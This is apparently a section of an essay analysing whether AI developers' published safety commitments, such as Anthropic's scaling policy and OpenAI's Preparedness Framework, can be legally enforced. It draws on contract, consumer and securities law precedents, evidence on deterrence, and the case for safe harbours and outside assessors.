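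Williams and Freund were less alarmed than other critics, partly because the promise had been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the policy's second version, which readers could easily miss, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund concluded that admitting the limits was better than retaining a promise the company would not follow, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

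They also argued that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals. That objection is hard to answer with the collective-action argument, because Anthropic can employ a stated number of safety researchers even if a rival is reckless.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, a promise it could keep without pausing. In July it changed the threshold test for automated research. Under the new test, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed on speed alone if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if it believed progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Its main commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines by this threshold, so the change affects when it would have to delay.

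On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems. That pledge is closer to the 2023 promise than anything in version 3.4 of the policy, but he made it in a public message, outside the policy and its amendment procedure. A claimant would prefer to quote the message, while Anthropic would probably point to the policy as the careful statement of what it had committed to.

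### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic's first revision of the year, OpenAI released its own new framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. It also contained a clause on what OpenAI might do if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could" then lower its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and meet three conditions:

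1. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

An outsider can verify the second condition by checking whether OpenAI made an announcement. The third ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least protective competitor. If a rival released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove many of its own and still be more protective, although the first condition should limit how far it goes.

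OpenAI now starts with its full safeguards and may lower them after a rival acts, while Anthropic starts with more modest promises and adds to them if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. OpenAI's version is easier to enforce in theory, because the company has to justify lowering its standard. To hold Anthropic to its stronger promise, someone would need to show what Anthropic believed about its competitors' unreleased models.

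However, competitors' conduct also affects every ordinary decision under OpenAI's framework. The group that recommends whether safeguards are sufficient must consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what rivals have released and how they protect it. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly each time. OpenAI could therefore argue that a rival's release had made a safeguard less useful without invoking the exception.

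The same update removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies covered political manipulation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer thezvi found this unconvincing because the framework's first version had defined a Critical level at which a model could "convince almost anyone to take action" against their own beliefs or interests. Once a company deletes a category, nobody can show that it released a model above that category's limit.

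### What withdrawing a promise achieves

Withdrawing a commitment changes what the company promises from then on. Suppose a hospital bought access to Claude in January 2025 because Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 in advance, then renewed in January 2026. The promise was in force at the purchase but had been withdrawn by the renewal, so the hospital could not reasonably have relied on it when it renewed.

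To win a claim over the first purchase, the hospital would have to show that its contract included the promise, or that Anthropic had misled it in 2025, for instance by promising something it had already decided not to do. A later change of mind is weak evidence of earlier dishonesty, but internal messages from 2024 that treated the promise as abandoned would be far stronger.

Withdrawing a commitment does not correct false statements a company has already made. If a developer falsely claimed in March that it had tested a model, the claim would still be false after a new policy in June dropped the testing requirement. Nor can a company apply new terms to information people gave it under the old ones without their agreement, as the FTC established in its case against Gateway Learning. A jury may still see the abandoned policy as evidence of which precautions the company once thought reasonable.

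Contract law offers a useful standard for companies withdrawing a promise, which is to give the withdrawal the same publicity as the promise. By that standard, a developer that announced a promise in a press release should not withdraw it in a changelog. In April 1865 the US government offered $25,000 for the capture of John Surratt, a suspected conspirator in Lincoln's assassination, and it withdrew the offer that November in a published order. A man who identified Surratt in Italy the following year had not heard of the withdrawal. The Supreme Court held in *Shuey v. United States* (1875) that he could not claim the reward, because the government had publicized the withdrawal as widely as the offer.

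The *Shuey* rule concerns offers, so among safety commitments it applies most directly to bounties. A researcher who had already begun the work would have a better claim than Surratt's pursuer, because modern American contract law generally stops a company from withdrawing such an offer once someone has started to perform. The bounty's rules may still allow withdrawal.

Announcing a future revision does not change the current text. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but it still used the framework to rate Astra in September. A developer would also have to publish and justify any material change to a framework that SB 53 covers.

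A statement can also become false while its wording stays the same. In July 2026, OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team that had been responsible for the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI described this as streamlining before a possible share listing. The framework gives the main decisions to a different group, so dissolving the team did not necessarily breach it. But a company that describes work in the present tense and then disbands the staff who do it needs to check that someone else has taken over.

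### Does enforcement discourage promises?

The history of privacy policies gives only limited support to companies' frequent argument that they will promise less if courts can hold them to what they publish. In 1998, the year of the GeoCities case, the FTC surveyed about 1,400 websites and found that only 14% gave any notice of how they handled personal information. In its 2000 survey, 88% of a sample of busier sites did. The samples were not fully comparable, and companies were also trying to head off legislation, but enforcement did not stop them from publishing privacy notices.

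The risk of being held to their privacy policies may have affected how companies wrote them. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos et al., 2021) analysed about a million archived policies and found that over two decades they doubled in length, became a school grade harder to read, and consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies. These findings are consistent with lawyers writing defensively, but new laws also required longer disclosures during that period, and a long policy is not necessarily vague.

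Environmental promises provide stronger evidence. In June 2024 Canada began to require companies to use recognised methods to substantiate environmental claims about their business. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, promptly removed almost everything from its website and blamed uncertainty about the new law. The federal government later proposed to repeal parts of the rule, saying that it had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. The timing leaves little doubt that the law prompted the removal, though the public may have lost little if the producers could not support their claims.

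In other cases, it is less clear whether companies were responding to the risk of lawsuits. South Pole, a climate consultancy that sells advice on science-based emissions targets, surveyed more than 1,200 large companies in 2022 and found that almost a quarter had set such targets but did not plan to publicise them. They may have feared lawsuits, or criticism from customers. Coca-Cola replaced its packaging goals in December 2024, just over three months after the D.C. Court of Appeals revived the suit against it. It had promised that by 2030 it would collect a bottle or can for every one it sold. Its new goal was to "help ensure" the collection of 70% to 75% by 2035. The company was also far behind its old goals, which could by itself explain the change.

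For AI, the clearest sign of deterrence is that securities lawyers advise companies to avoid words such as "all" and "every" and to prefer plain language to technical terms. In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition" and deals with SB 53 elsewhere. This keeps the voluntary policy further from the statute, as does the wider practice of maintaining two documents.

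The law is less likely to explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Version 3.0 came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic had already chosen a different document as its statutory framework. Its published reasons for the change concern competition, testing and politics. A company might not admit to fearing lawsuits, but these reasons are enough to explain the change.

However, a company may keep making public statements about safety even after being sued over earlier ones. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over what it had said about monitoring and containing its models. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company uses sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring from training to deployment. A company under that much public pressure may need to reassure people more than it needs to avoid giving plaintiffs new statements to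 cite.

### What an unenforceable promise costs

The deterrence argument holds only if the public benefits from promises that nobody can enforce. It sometimes does, because employees and journalists can embarrass a company that misses a published goal. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, even though no court could have ordered it to.

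But people also act on promises they think are firm. Williams and Freund write that many readers took Anthropic's commitment to pause as binding and that the company did not correct them. A legislator with that impression might have seen less need for a statute, and an engineer might have taken a job at Anthropic because of it. Neither would have an obvious legal claim when Anthropic withdrew the promise.

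How much legal liability deters developers from publishing ambitious goals depends on what the law punishes. If it punishes a developer for missing an ambitious goal, the developer will set easier goals, and the public will learn less about what it was trying to do. If it punishes only false accounts of what the developer has done or intends, an honest developer can still publish the ambitious goal and report that it failed. Most consumer and securities law is closer to punishing false accounts. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework is closer to punishing missed goals, so the argument about deterrence is strongest there.

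### Minimum content, safe harbours and outside checks

Requiring minimum content would stop developers from escaping liability by promising less. It would also address Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, because every large developer would face the same rule. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for something similar. According to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна), OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, partly so that cautious companies don't lose out commercially. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor the model well enough.

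Deciding what the law should require is difficult. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a legislature is unlikely to know better. A more modest law could instead regulate the form of a promise. For each safeguard, a developer would have to state what triggers it, who decides, what record would show compliance and which actions by competitors would excuse the developer from applying it. The developer could still choose a weak safeguard, but readers could use these details to see that it was weak.

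A safe harbour would make it less legally risky for companies to be candid. The 1995 securities reform, in which Congress protected forward-looking statements, offers some evidence that this works. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied 523 technology and pharmaceutical companies and found that after the reform, more of them issued forecasts and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was greater among companies at higher risk of being sued, which suggests that fear of litigation had kept some of them quiet.

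For AI developers, a safe harbour would suit goals, estimates and early accounts of an incident, provided that the developer corrected them when it learned more. It would be much less suitable for statements about completed tests, because a developer can check its records before publishing. SB 53's exception for good-faith statements does not distinguish between these two groups. A broad safe harbour could also lead developers to fill safety reports with standard warnings, as companies already do in prospectuses.

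Another weakness is that developers mostly report on themselves, and outside checks address this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day California sued, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. OpenAI has set protocols for a secure workplace on its premises, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

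Anthropic commissions a review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure and "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their disagreements, but not confidential information.

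An assessor with good access could confirm whether monitoring was running during a test, which would have been useful before July 2026. But assessors can report only on what the company lets them see. The programme is also a voluntary commitment, so OpenAI could end it as easily as it can rewrite its framework, unless a statute or its contracts with the assessors prevent this.
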